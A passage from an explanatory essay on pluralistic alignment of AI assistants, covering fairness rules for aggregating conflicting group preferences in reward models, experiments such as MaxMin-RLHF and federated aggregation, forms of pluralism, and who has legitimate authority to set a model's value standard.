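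Rawls also intended the maximin principle for the basic structure of society, its main political and economic institutions. Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply to the antibiotic example, which is that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answers that scale cannot be what matters, because the same conflict arises when a country allocates medical resources among hundreds of thousands of people. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether private companies belong to the basic structure, since some philosophers include only institutions with legal powers of coercion.

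Even if an AI company does belong, the conditions for maximin often don't hold. The developer may know how many users each group has and can replace the model within months, and dissatisfied users may be able to switch to a competitor. The argument is more plausible for a system that people can't avoid and whose mistakes they can't reverse, such as one that decides who receives a welfare benefit. Applying the principle to each system separately may still not make society fair, as *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues.

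All these rules also require losses to be comparable between groups. Harsanyi proposes comparing them by imagining oneself with another person's circumstances and tastes. For example, whether a diet of fish is fair to students depends on whether they like fish. Such comparisons are uncertain, but people make them whenever they decide which friend needs help more. If a poor answer about a prognosis does twice as much harm to B's patients as to A's, B's losses have to be doubled, which changes every result.

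| What the developer minimises | p if errors are equally harmful | p if B's losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, groups weighted equally | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Worst-group regret | 0.55 | 0.49 |

One rule returned 0.5 whenever two groups were on opposite sides of 0.5, but only because it treated equal losses as equally harmful.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

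Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people choose behind a veil. They recruited 2,508 participants online for five studies and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some members had much richer fields than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. One group of participants made this choice before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew.

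| Study | Recruited | Setting | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, veil compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 times (95% interval 2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

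If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil. That choice was also fairly stable behind the veil. After the round, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. The corresponding figures for the opposite principle were 29% and 33%.

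Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to concern for fairness. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. The effect also persisted in study 4, where participants had nobody else to be fair to, and disappeared in study 5, which did not use the words "most disadvantaged".

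Participants in the experiments chose between only two principles, with a bonus of up to £1.50 at stake. They all wanted the same thing, more trees. The results are therefore much more relevant to how an assistant should distribute its help than to which answer it should give when groups want opposite ones.

### When one group can hold back the rest

Suppose 99 groups endorse the frank answer at 90% and one small group endorses it at 0%. Averaging the groups equally gives an output of 89%, while minimising the worst regret gives 45%. The small group's regret falls from 0.79 to 0.20, and regret in each of the other 99 rises from almost zero to 0.20. The small group could have this much influence with only one member. Critics call this a veto, although the group can pull the output only halfway towards its own view.

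Harsanyi objects that a worst-case rule puts the interests of the worst-off person above everybody else's, even when that person has almost nothing to gain. The objection applies most directly to worst-group loss, since a group with a high unavoidable loss can stay worst off whatever the developer does. Regret is less vulnerable because a group with little to gain has little regret, but a worst-case rule based on regret still gives the group with the highest regret priority over any number of others.

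One reply is to limit how much weight any group can have. Mohri and colleagues' framework permits this, and *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021) generalises maximin in a similar way, replacing the worst-off individual with the lowest of several weighted averages. If no group's weight can exceed 20% and the developer averages the groups' regrets using the worst allowed weights, the output in the example is 0.72. The small group still has 20 times the weight of an equal share, so the developer has to defend the cap.

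Another reply is to guarantee every group a minimum and then maximise the average. Weidinger and colleagues note that Frohlich and others found support for such hybrid principles behind the veil in earlier experiments. With three raters from A for every one from B, a developer could minimise average loss while keeping every group's regret at or below 0.2025. The output then falls from 0.725 to 0.65, which is closer to A's view than the 0.55 that minimises the worst regret. But the limit has to be loose enough to work. For the 100 groups, the same limit again gives 0.45, and for A and B, no output can keep both regrets below 0.1225.

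A floor of rights avoids some of these conflicts because it doesn't require measuring losses. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and later added that a society must first meet the basic needs people have to satisfy to use those liberties. In the prognosis example, a developer could first require the assistant to respect every patient's right to ask for the truth and right not to hear it. Both rights can be unconditional because one patient's use of them takes nothing from another. The groups would then have to compromise only on what the assistant should suggest when nobody knows the patient's wishes.

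## Pluralistic alignment and the population it refers to

When a developer trains a chatbot with a single reward model, pooling the raters' comparisons produces a compromise between groups that depends on who did the rating. This happens even though the developer doesn't have to choose between average loss, worst-group loss and regret.

### How one reward model averages the groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what the fitting does. Suppose a share η(u) of the comparisons comes from group u, whose members prefer the first of two answers with probability p_u. The reward model receives no information about the raters' groups, so the best it can do is match how often the whole pool prefers the first answer:

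p = Σ η(u) p_u

The shares η(u) are the mixture weights λ under another name.

Suppose the question about the prognosis is a choice between telling the patient and leaving it to the family, and 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer telling. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for telling minus the reward for leaving it to the family is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer telling. This difference is 2.20 for a reward model fitted to group A alone and −1.39 for one fitted to group B alone.

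| Raters from A for each rater from B | Pooled p | Pooled reward gap | Distance from A's own gap | Distance from B's own gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 3.02 |

In every row the pooled reward favours telling the patient, so a language model that simply maximised it would always give that answer.

With two groups, the pooled p differs from a group's own p_u by 1 − η(u) times the difference between the groups. The mismatch therefore grows with the group's distinctness and shrinks with its share of the ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version for reward models with many features:

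‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here φ* stands for the reward parameters fitted to everyone, φ_u for those fitted to group u alone, and D for an upper bound on the size of the features. ε measures how much group u's preferences differ from those of the other groups. With two groups, it is the distance between their preference distributions, which is 0.7 in the example.

Their main theorem carries this over to the language model. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it loses, by its own reward function, when it gets the shared model instead of one trained for it alone. The theorem is

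alignment gap ≥ c · ε(1 − η(u))

where c depends on the features and on how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The proof sketch squares the reward mismatch but the published formula does not, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

When groups want different things, any model they share leaves at least one of them with some regret. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their finding as an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but the alignment gap in that result is a form of this regret, so a different training method can only change which group bears it and how much.

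MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best fits that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats these two steps. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of group B's rewards would not change the predicted choices. Which group has the lowest reward therefore depends partly on where the developer sets zero. Minimising the largest regret of any group would avoid this problem, because regret depends only on differences in reward.

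In the first experiment with MaxMin-RLHF, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80%, wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one review could satisfy both. Groups A and B are much harder to satisfy together because they want opposite answers.

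In another test, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on mixtures of both groups' choices and measured how often it predicted each group's. They report the unweighted average of the two accuracies. The last column below instead weights them by the number of raters in each group.

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Plain average | Average weighted by raters |
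|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When majority raters outnumber minority raters ten to one in the training data, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. A developer whose test set had the same mix of raters would see an accuracy of 0.689, slightly above the balanced model's, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

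With the same two groups, they trained the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untrained version's. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 60% of those judged by the minority's. Training with a single reward model, when majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, gave win rates of 55.1% and 45.1% respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the minority's gain of about 15 points is substantial.

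### What comparisons leave out

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and several of its results apply to reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers the developer includes.

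Suppose 60% of raters rank telling the patient first, leaving it to the family second and avoiding the subject last. The other 40% rank leaving it to the family first, avoiding the subject second and telling the patient last.

| Answer | Comparisons won if everyone is honest | Comparisons won if the 60% pretend to like the family option least |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient | 60% | 60% |
| Leave it to the family | 70% | 40% |
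| Avoid the subject | 20% | 50% |

Most raters prefer telling the patient to either alternative, but leaving it to the family has the highest count because every rater ranks it above avoiding the subject. If avoiding the subject had not been an option, telling the patient would have won by 60 to 40. The last column shows that the majority can also make its first choice win by misreporting its second. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters in general have this incentive to misreport.

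Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a university admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a fifth of users have low incomes and gain 1 unit of utility from the mention, while the rest lose 0.15 because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.08. But if everyone chooses the answer they like better, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

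People choose less consistently than this when they hardly care, and the inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model each user as choosing one answer over another with probability σ(β × the difference in utility), where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, low-income users would pick the answer with the grant 99% of the time, and other users would pick it 32% of the time. That answer would then win about 46% of comparisons, closer but still a loss.

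They measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the least favourable population. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so for every method there is a population in which it achieves only about 39% of the best average. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially in β when training has to keep the model near its starting point, as it usually does. The paper describes RLHF as serving a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons.

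An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion for large β, even when the model has to stay near its starting point. It looks for a mixture of answers that no rival mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. These results describe worst cases, and RLHF may do much better with real populations. Distortion also measures only average utility, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to groups.

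A developer can find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out which standard each rater had used. Wide ranges showed that the data mixed two standards.

They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. On prompts designed to extract harmful replies, the reward model preferred the harmful reply in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two points. This caution makes sense for safety, but on questions of value it would give a lot of influence to whichever raters disliked an answer most.

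### Federated tests of different rules

If groups keep their data private, the server can combine their rewards instead of their comparisons. This makes the averaging visible, because someone has to write the rule for combining them. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have tested several such rules on opinion surveys.

The team first needed a way to score answers on each group's behalf. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a model that takes a few of a group's survey answers and predicts how the group's members would answer other questions. They trained it by federated averaging (FedAvg) on international surveys by the Pew Research Center, with each group as a client. On groups left out of training, its predictions were about 4% better than those of a model trained on centralised data.

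They also report that it converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds compared with 1,180 passes through the centralised data. But each federated round included six passes through a client's data, so fewer rounds did not mean less computation.

In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), this predictor supplies the rewards. The server's language model answers a survey question, either by giving the share of people who would choose each option or by ranking the options. Each group's copy of the predictor scores the answer by how closely it matches the group's predicted opinions, and the group returns only the score. The server then combines the scores into one reward, using one of three rules:

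- The average rule takes the mean of the groups' scores.
- The minimum rule takes the lowest score.
- The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far.

Under the adaptive rule, the server keeps a running average h of each group's scores and makes the group's weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' scores are almost equal, the server goes back to the plain average.

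The table gives some of the main results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B are small open models.

| Test | Average rule: mean / worst group | Minimum rule: mean / worst group | Adaptive rule: mean / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking options (Gemma) | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, predicting shares (Gemma) | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
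| US groups, ranking options (Llama) | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

In the headline result, adaptive weights improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging (0.461 against 0.359, in the first row). However, the original Gemma model already scored 0.434 for its worst group. An earlier training stage, on the most common answer across all groups, had reduced this to 0.329, so most of the 28% gain recovered performance lost in that stage. In the second row, the gain over averaging was 4%.

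The adaptive rule did not always score higher. The minimum rule gave the worst group a slightly higher score in the third row. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted shares for US groups, the minimum rule also had the higher mean, 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to respond to the adaptive weights.

In an earlier comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the choice of aggregation rule sometimes made no difference to the reported errors. With one distance measure as the reward, the adaptive, minimum and average rules all had a mean error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew surveys may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

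A model can also score highly in these tests without serving the groups well. The question in the prompt is what "a typical group" would choose, without naming one, so every country gets the same answer. The scores for countries' shares come from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. By the published formula, with base-2 logarithms, a shared output of 0.55 would score 0.88 with group A and 0.90 with group B. Both scores are above the 0.843 in the table, although A and B mostly want opposite answers.

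A more basic problem is that *APPA* uses the predictor's output as the "ground truth" for each group's opinion, both to train the language model and to test it, because the surveys didn't cover every question in every country. If FedAvg pulled the predictions for a country with little data towards the opinions of countries with more, the reward and the test would share the error, and the country could score well despite it. Testing on questions that the country's respondents had actually answered would help detect this.

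### Three forms of pluralism

A model can deal with disagreement by outputting one compromise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three other approaches. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. A steerable model takes on whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

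| Form | Response to the question about the prognosis | Reference population | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains both views | The people whose support makes an answer reasonable | How much support is enough, and what to exclude anyway |
| Steerable | 0.9 for a user from A, 0.2 for a user from B | The group or perspective specified | Which perspectives the model may adopt, and how far |
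| Distributional | 0.55 or 0.725 | The population to be matched | Who belongs to it, and in what proportions |

Under the Overton form, whether the model presents both views can still depend on how many people from A and B are polled. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. Suppose the minimum is 30%. If the poll has equal numbers from A and B, 45% oppose the frank answer and the model presents both views. If it has three people from A for every one from B, only 27.5% oppose the frank answer, so the view that most of B holds counts as unreasonable and the model leaves it out.

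A lower threshold would keep B's view but also admit more fringe opinions. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, which again requires specifying a population. For the prognosis, an assistant could report the figures for A and B separately without having to weight them.

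Early pluralistic systems combined a main language model with several models of particular communities and had another model summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. This takes less computation, but someone still has to decide which perspectives the training should reward.

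Steering suits people who want different things and say so, but it becomes risky when a developer infers what they want from the group they belong to. A fifth of group B endorse the frank answer, so an assistant that told every user from B to leave the matter to the family would give one in five of them advice they disagree with. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can lead to stereotyping. They add that some attributes, such as hatred of a group, may have to be off limits, and that deciding which ones is difficult in the same way as deciding what is reasonable.

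Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, where the aim is to reproduce how opinion divides, but it works badly for advice. If an assistant recommends telling the patient in a random 55% of conversations, its recommendation will match the opinion of a user from A 54% of the time and a user from B 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it's unclear who the target population should be for a general-purpose chatbot.

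A model can be trained to match a chosen population's answers, at least on questions similar to those it was trained on. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with one billion parameters on the answer shares from US opinion surveys. On new questions from the same surveys, the average distance between the model's answer shares and the real ones fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Transfer to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics, and a version trained on answers from a quiz show lost some of its creative ability.

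*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes that researchers specify what a model should do with disagreement separately from whose opinions count as the reference. It divides reference groups into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. Its survey of work available by mid-October 2026 found 29 papers that specified both, mostly on steerable and distributional pluralism. The only four on Overton pluralism used whole populations, and none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a subgroup.

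The distinction matters because a model can match a population perfectly and still get every group wrong. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and the model swaps the two figures. Similarly, if a model answers 0.2 for users from A and 0.9 for users from B, its average over equal numbers of each is 0.55, which is the true overall share. Testing each group separately would reveal the mistake.

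Statistics can't settle which population to use. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that deciding which populations to include and how to weight them is a policy choice. They also ask who an answer is reasonable for. They propose weighting perspectives by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are, and showing users which populations contributed to an answer. This would make the choice easier to inspect, but someone would have to justify the additional weights.

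### Can personalisation remove the need for a shared standard?

Most of these conflicts arise because people with different values get the same answer. One objection is that if every user had a personal assistant, nobody would need to ask which population to use as the reference. A's patients would hear the prognosis, the families of B's patients would handle it, and anyone who disagreed with their group could say so.

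Personalisation is right for many requests. One user's preference for short replies, or for a particular religious perspective on grief, does not harm other users, and a developer who averages such preferences makes the product worse for no benefit. Personalisation reduces the number of questions on which a developer has to compromise, but some of the hardest ones remain.

Sorensen and colleagues expect users to customise an assistant within guardrails. The guardrails have to apply to everyone, because the people they are meant to restrain could otherwise switch them off. A company that won't let an assistant pressure a patient into hearing a prognosis, or lie to a patient who asks what the prognosis is, has therefore set a standard for all users that some would reject.

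An assistant also needs a default, because a new user has revealed nothing and many people never change their settings. For them the output is again 0.55, 0.725 or whatever else the developer has chosen. The assistant could ask what the user wants, as Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors do. This is a better default than guessing, but it is not neutral, because patients who are asked whether they want to hear their prognosis may infer that there is bad news, which some families in B would have wanted to avoid.

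The person using the assistant may not be the one most affected. Suppose a son asks for help with a message that hides the prognosis from his mother, who would want to know. An assistant personalised to the son would help him, but one personalised to the mother would not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes the users, designers and companies on whose behalf a system acts from the people it affects. Their interests can conflict, so a system can serve one group while failing the other. Fitting the assistant more closely to the son's preferences does not resolve his conflict with his mother, so a rule about what users may do to other people has to cover both of them.

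Personalisation can also be hard to check against a wider standard. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field rather than a form of pluralistic alignment, because predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. A company could therefore report high user satisfaction while its assistant misrepresented B's views to everyone outside B. A model that matches the population may also give a particular user poor advice.

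Some disagreements are about facts. If some people reject the frank answer because they believe that patients die sooner after hearing a prognosis, an assistant that agreed to keep them satisfied would tell users from A and B different things about the same medical evidence. Sorensen and colleagues reserve the Overton treatment for questions without an established correct answer. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second test also depends on a population, and large majorities have sometimes been wrong. A developer can't leave each user to decide which questions the assistant should treat as settled, because people who hold a mistaken belief seldom know it is mistaken.

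## Who may set the standard: procedural legitimacy

Under any form of pluralism a developer adopts, someone decides which groups to count, how much weight each gets and which questions the model treats as settled. People who dislike the result can object to the decision and also question that person's right to make it for everyone else. A decision has procedural legitimacy when the process behind it, including who could take part, gives people a reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently.

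### Legitimacy, justice, acceptance and accuracy

Suppose a company sets its assistant's output on the prognosis question at 0.55. That figure is accurate if the company was aiming for the share of endorsers in an equal mix of groups A and B. Surveying more people could confirm it to another decimal place, but wouldn't show that an equal mix was the right target.

Justice of outcome concerns how people fare. A manager who picks 0.55 alone may treat both groups fairly, while a well-run vote may treat B badly. Acceptance is whether people go along with the decision. B's families may keep using the assistant because they have never heard of the number, or because their hospital offers nothing else. Social scientists sometimes call this kind of acceptance "legitimacy", but people can accept a decision that nobody had the standing to make.

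*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* describes a common view of procedural fairness, that a procedure is unfair if it arbitrarily favours one person or group, or the claims of some over those of others. This standard covers both how an institution adopts a policy and how software applies it to individuals. A company may have chosen the value 0.55 arbitrarily even if its software applies it consistently to every user.

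In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice.

| Kind | Is there a separate standard for the right outcome? | Does the procedure reach it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Always | Whoever cuts the cake takes the last slice |
| Imperfect | Yes | Not always | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Whatever results is fair | A series of fair bets |

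Labelling scans for a validation set is a case of imperfect procedural justice, because a tissue sample can show whether a scan contains a tumour, and a panel of radiologists will sometimes get it wrong. No such test can show how much weight groups A and B should get. But choosing the weights isn't purely procedural either, because some outcomes are bad however people arrive at them. For example, an output of 0.95 gives both groups a higher loss than 0.9 does, so it wouldn't be a sensible compromise even if people voted for it.

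Rawls uses another category, quasi-pure procedural justice, for legislation. Laws are just if they fall within an allowed range and a properly constituted legislature has enacted them. This category fits the choice of a reference best. In the example, the losses confine the output to between 0.2 and 0.9, and patients' rights to ask for the truth or to refuse it restrict what the assistant may do. Within those limits, a procedure has to settle the choice. Rawls adds that the result of a pure procedure counts as fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. If the same holds here, a developer can't defend 0.55 by pointing out that a fair vote might have produced it.

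### The argument for a fair procedure

The case for a fair procedure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data alone does not determine the reference distribution.
2. The choice of reference decides whose contributions count and whom the model serves.
3. People bound by such a choice are owed a say in it, or a justification of it.
4. So whoever chooses the reference needs a fair procedure for doing so.

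Data doesn't determine the reference for questions of value. Every output between 0.2 and 0.9 is best for some mixture of A and B, so collecting more ratings can't settle which of these outputs to choose. Data settles much more for questions of fact, although someone still has to decide how many test scans should come from each hospital.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that reasonable people disagree about which norms are correct, whether there is a single correct set, and how anyone could find it, so we can't establish a standard's legitimacy just by showing that it follows the correct norms. This leaves what they call a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic methods hope to fill with a political justification. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, likewise holds that the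 main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. The gap exists only where there is serious doubt, so no vote is needed to establish, for example, that an assistant shouldn't invent a prognosis.

The choice of reference matters much more in some cases than in others. If gold questions are written from group A's point of view, an honest rater from group B has almost no chance of being hired, but translating English quality standards into other languages barely changed what models knew about different regions. A research team that compares two image classifiers on its own test set owes outsiders very little, while a company that uses a score to divide a payment owes the contributors at least an explanation.

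The most disputed premise is that people are owed a say or a justification. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) presents an argument for it that he developed with Geoff Keeling. Two popular targets for alignment are the user's intentions and the ideal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Gabriel argues that both are incomplete and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. He argues that developers should align systems with principles produced by fair processes.

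Steingrüber and Baum are more cautious. They consider the complaints that letting experts choose gives some people illegitimate authority over others and that it lets some people illegitimately coerce others. They find the coercion complaint more promising, but its supporters must show that alignment can really coerce users, that the coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that a procedure run by experts cannot prevent it.

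An assistant that suggests leaving bad news to the family hardly coerces a user who can ignore the suggestion, but software that blocks patients from seeing their own test results might be coercive. In an essay on justice, Gabriel applies the demand for public justification to AI used in a society's basic institutions, where systems must also support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes. So the premise is strong for public services and for systems people can't avoid, but it needs more support for optional products.

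The argument supports a fair procedure for setting contested weights, but not for every line of a model's rules. A developer can justify some rules to people without giving them a say, just as a hospital can justify its hygiene rules to patients without polling them. When people disagree about values, however, no justification of the content will satisfy all of them, so the developer can only defend how it made the choice. The procedure could be a vote, a deliberation, or a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

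Collecting human feedback doesn't amount to a legitimate procedure for setting the standard. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov have criticised three methods that others present as democratic: crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a model, and that either experts or the public could supply the norms. Ziems and colleagues observe that annotators do the labelling, but the project managers and clients above them often choose which values get priority. If raters all follow one company's instructions, adding more of them may not give them any more say over the standard.

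### A company's right to set its own standard

A developer might answer that it may set whatever standard it likes for its own product, since anyone who objects can leave. Newspapers choose an editorial line without asking their readers, and a clinic that treats only patients like A's may reasonably buy only A's ratings. Competition can also give people more influence than casting one vote among millions.

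Leaving is less useful when the alternatives share the same standard. *Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2022) argues that evaluation is a form of power. A benchmark turns an aim into a target, and researchers who adopt the benchmark work towards that target. A few people usually build a benchmark that many others then follow, so Bommasani asks whether it imposes the values of the few on the many. He answers that a benchmark gets its power from adoption, and that early adopters choose it freely, so its power is generally legitimate at first.

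The continued use of a benchmark is harder to defend. Reviewers expect authors to compare a new model with earlier ones, and the easiest way is to reuse the benchmarks in the earlier papers. A benchmark can therefore stay popular after researchers have found serious faults in it. Creating a rival is also expensive. Bommasani notes that running HELM, a broad set of tests, cost almost $40,000 plus about 20,000 hours on specialised chips, and that the people who create evaluations tend to work at elite universities and large companies.

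The argument from voluntary adoption has a further weakness when evaluators apply it to contributors. Model builders choose which benchmark or validation set to adopt. Their consent can make the standard legitimate for them, but a rater from B whom they score against it has not agreed to it. The rater could refuse the work, but that is a real option only if other buyers use a different reference.

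Many other people can't leave at all. Ziems and colleagues point out that people who write web pages often don't know that developers have trained on their text. When a doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes, it affects patients who never use it themselves and can't switch the doctor to a competitor. Even direct users have little control over how developers design these systems. The case for a right to set one's own standard is therefore strongest when a product has informed users, real competitors and few effects on anyone else.

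### What experts can decide

Some people would leave the choice to specialists because specialists know more, which is often a good reason on matters of fact. Defenders of voting sometimes respond with Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
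|---|---|---|
| 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 101 | 40% | 2% |
| 11 | 80% | 99% |

As the last row shows, a small panel of specialists can do as well as a much larger group of less reliable voters. Steingrüber and Baum make the general point that supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too. They add that real voters almost never meet its original assumptions, although weaker versions exist. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which conflicts with the doubt about this that motivated the case for voting.

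Oncologists are better placed than the public to judge whether patients die sooner after hearing a prognosis, but their training doesn't determine how much one person's wishes should count against another's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that a highly capable model's intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values.

This suggests dividing the work, and Steingrüber and Baum describe several ways to do it. Experts could handle some situations and the public others. Or the public could name the considerations that matter, and experts could then add missing ones or veto particular ones. For the prognosis, doctors could check the claims about survival, and patients and families could decide how to weigh candour against the family's role. People will dispute the division in places, because those who hold a value strongly often believe the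 facts support it.

### When a vote restores the majority's reference

Voting seems to bring back the original problem, even though the procedure is democratic in form. If A has three members for every member of B and people vote with their group, the vote sets the output at A's preferred 0.9. This is worse for B than the 0.725 that comes from pooling everyone's ratings without a vote.

One remedy is to respect claims in proportion to their strength, which is how the philosopher John Broome understands fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on his view and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. A majority vote isn't proportional, since 51% of the votes decide the whole outcome. It also gives a dying patient's claim the same weight as a healthy voter's passing opinion.

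A lottery would give B a share of the influence. For example, the developer could use A's output of 0.9 with probability 3/4 and B's output of 0.2 with probability 1/4.

| Procedure, with A three times as large as B | Output | Expected regret in A | Expected regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.9 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Weighted average | 0.725 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

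B does better with the lottery than with the vote, but both groups do better still with the average. Squared error grows faster than distance, so a moderate error every time adds up to less than an occasional large one. A lottery makes more sense when no halfway answer exists, for example when the developer can train on only one group's definition of a term.

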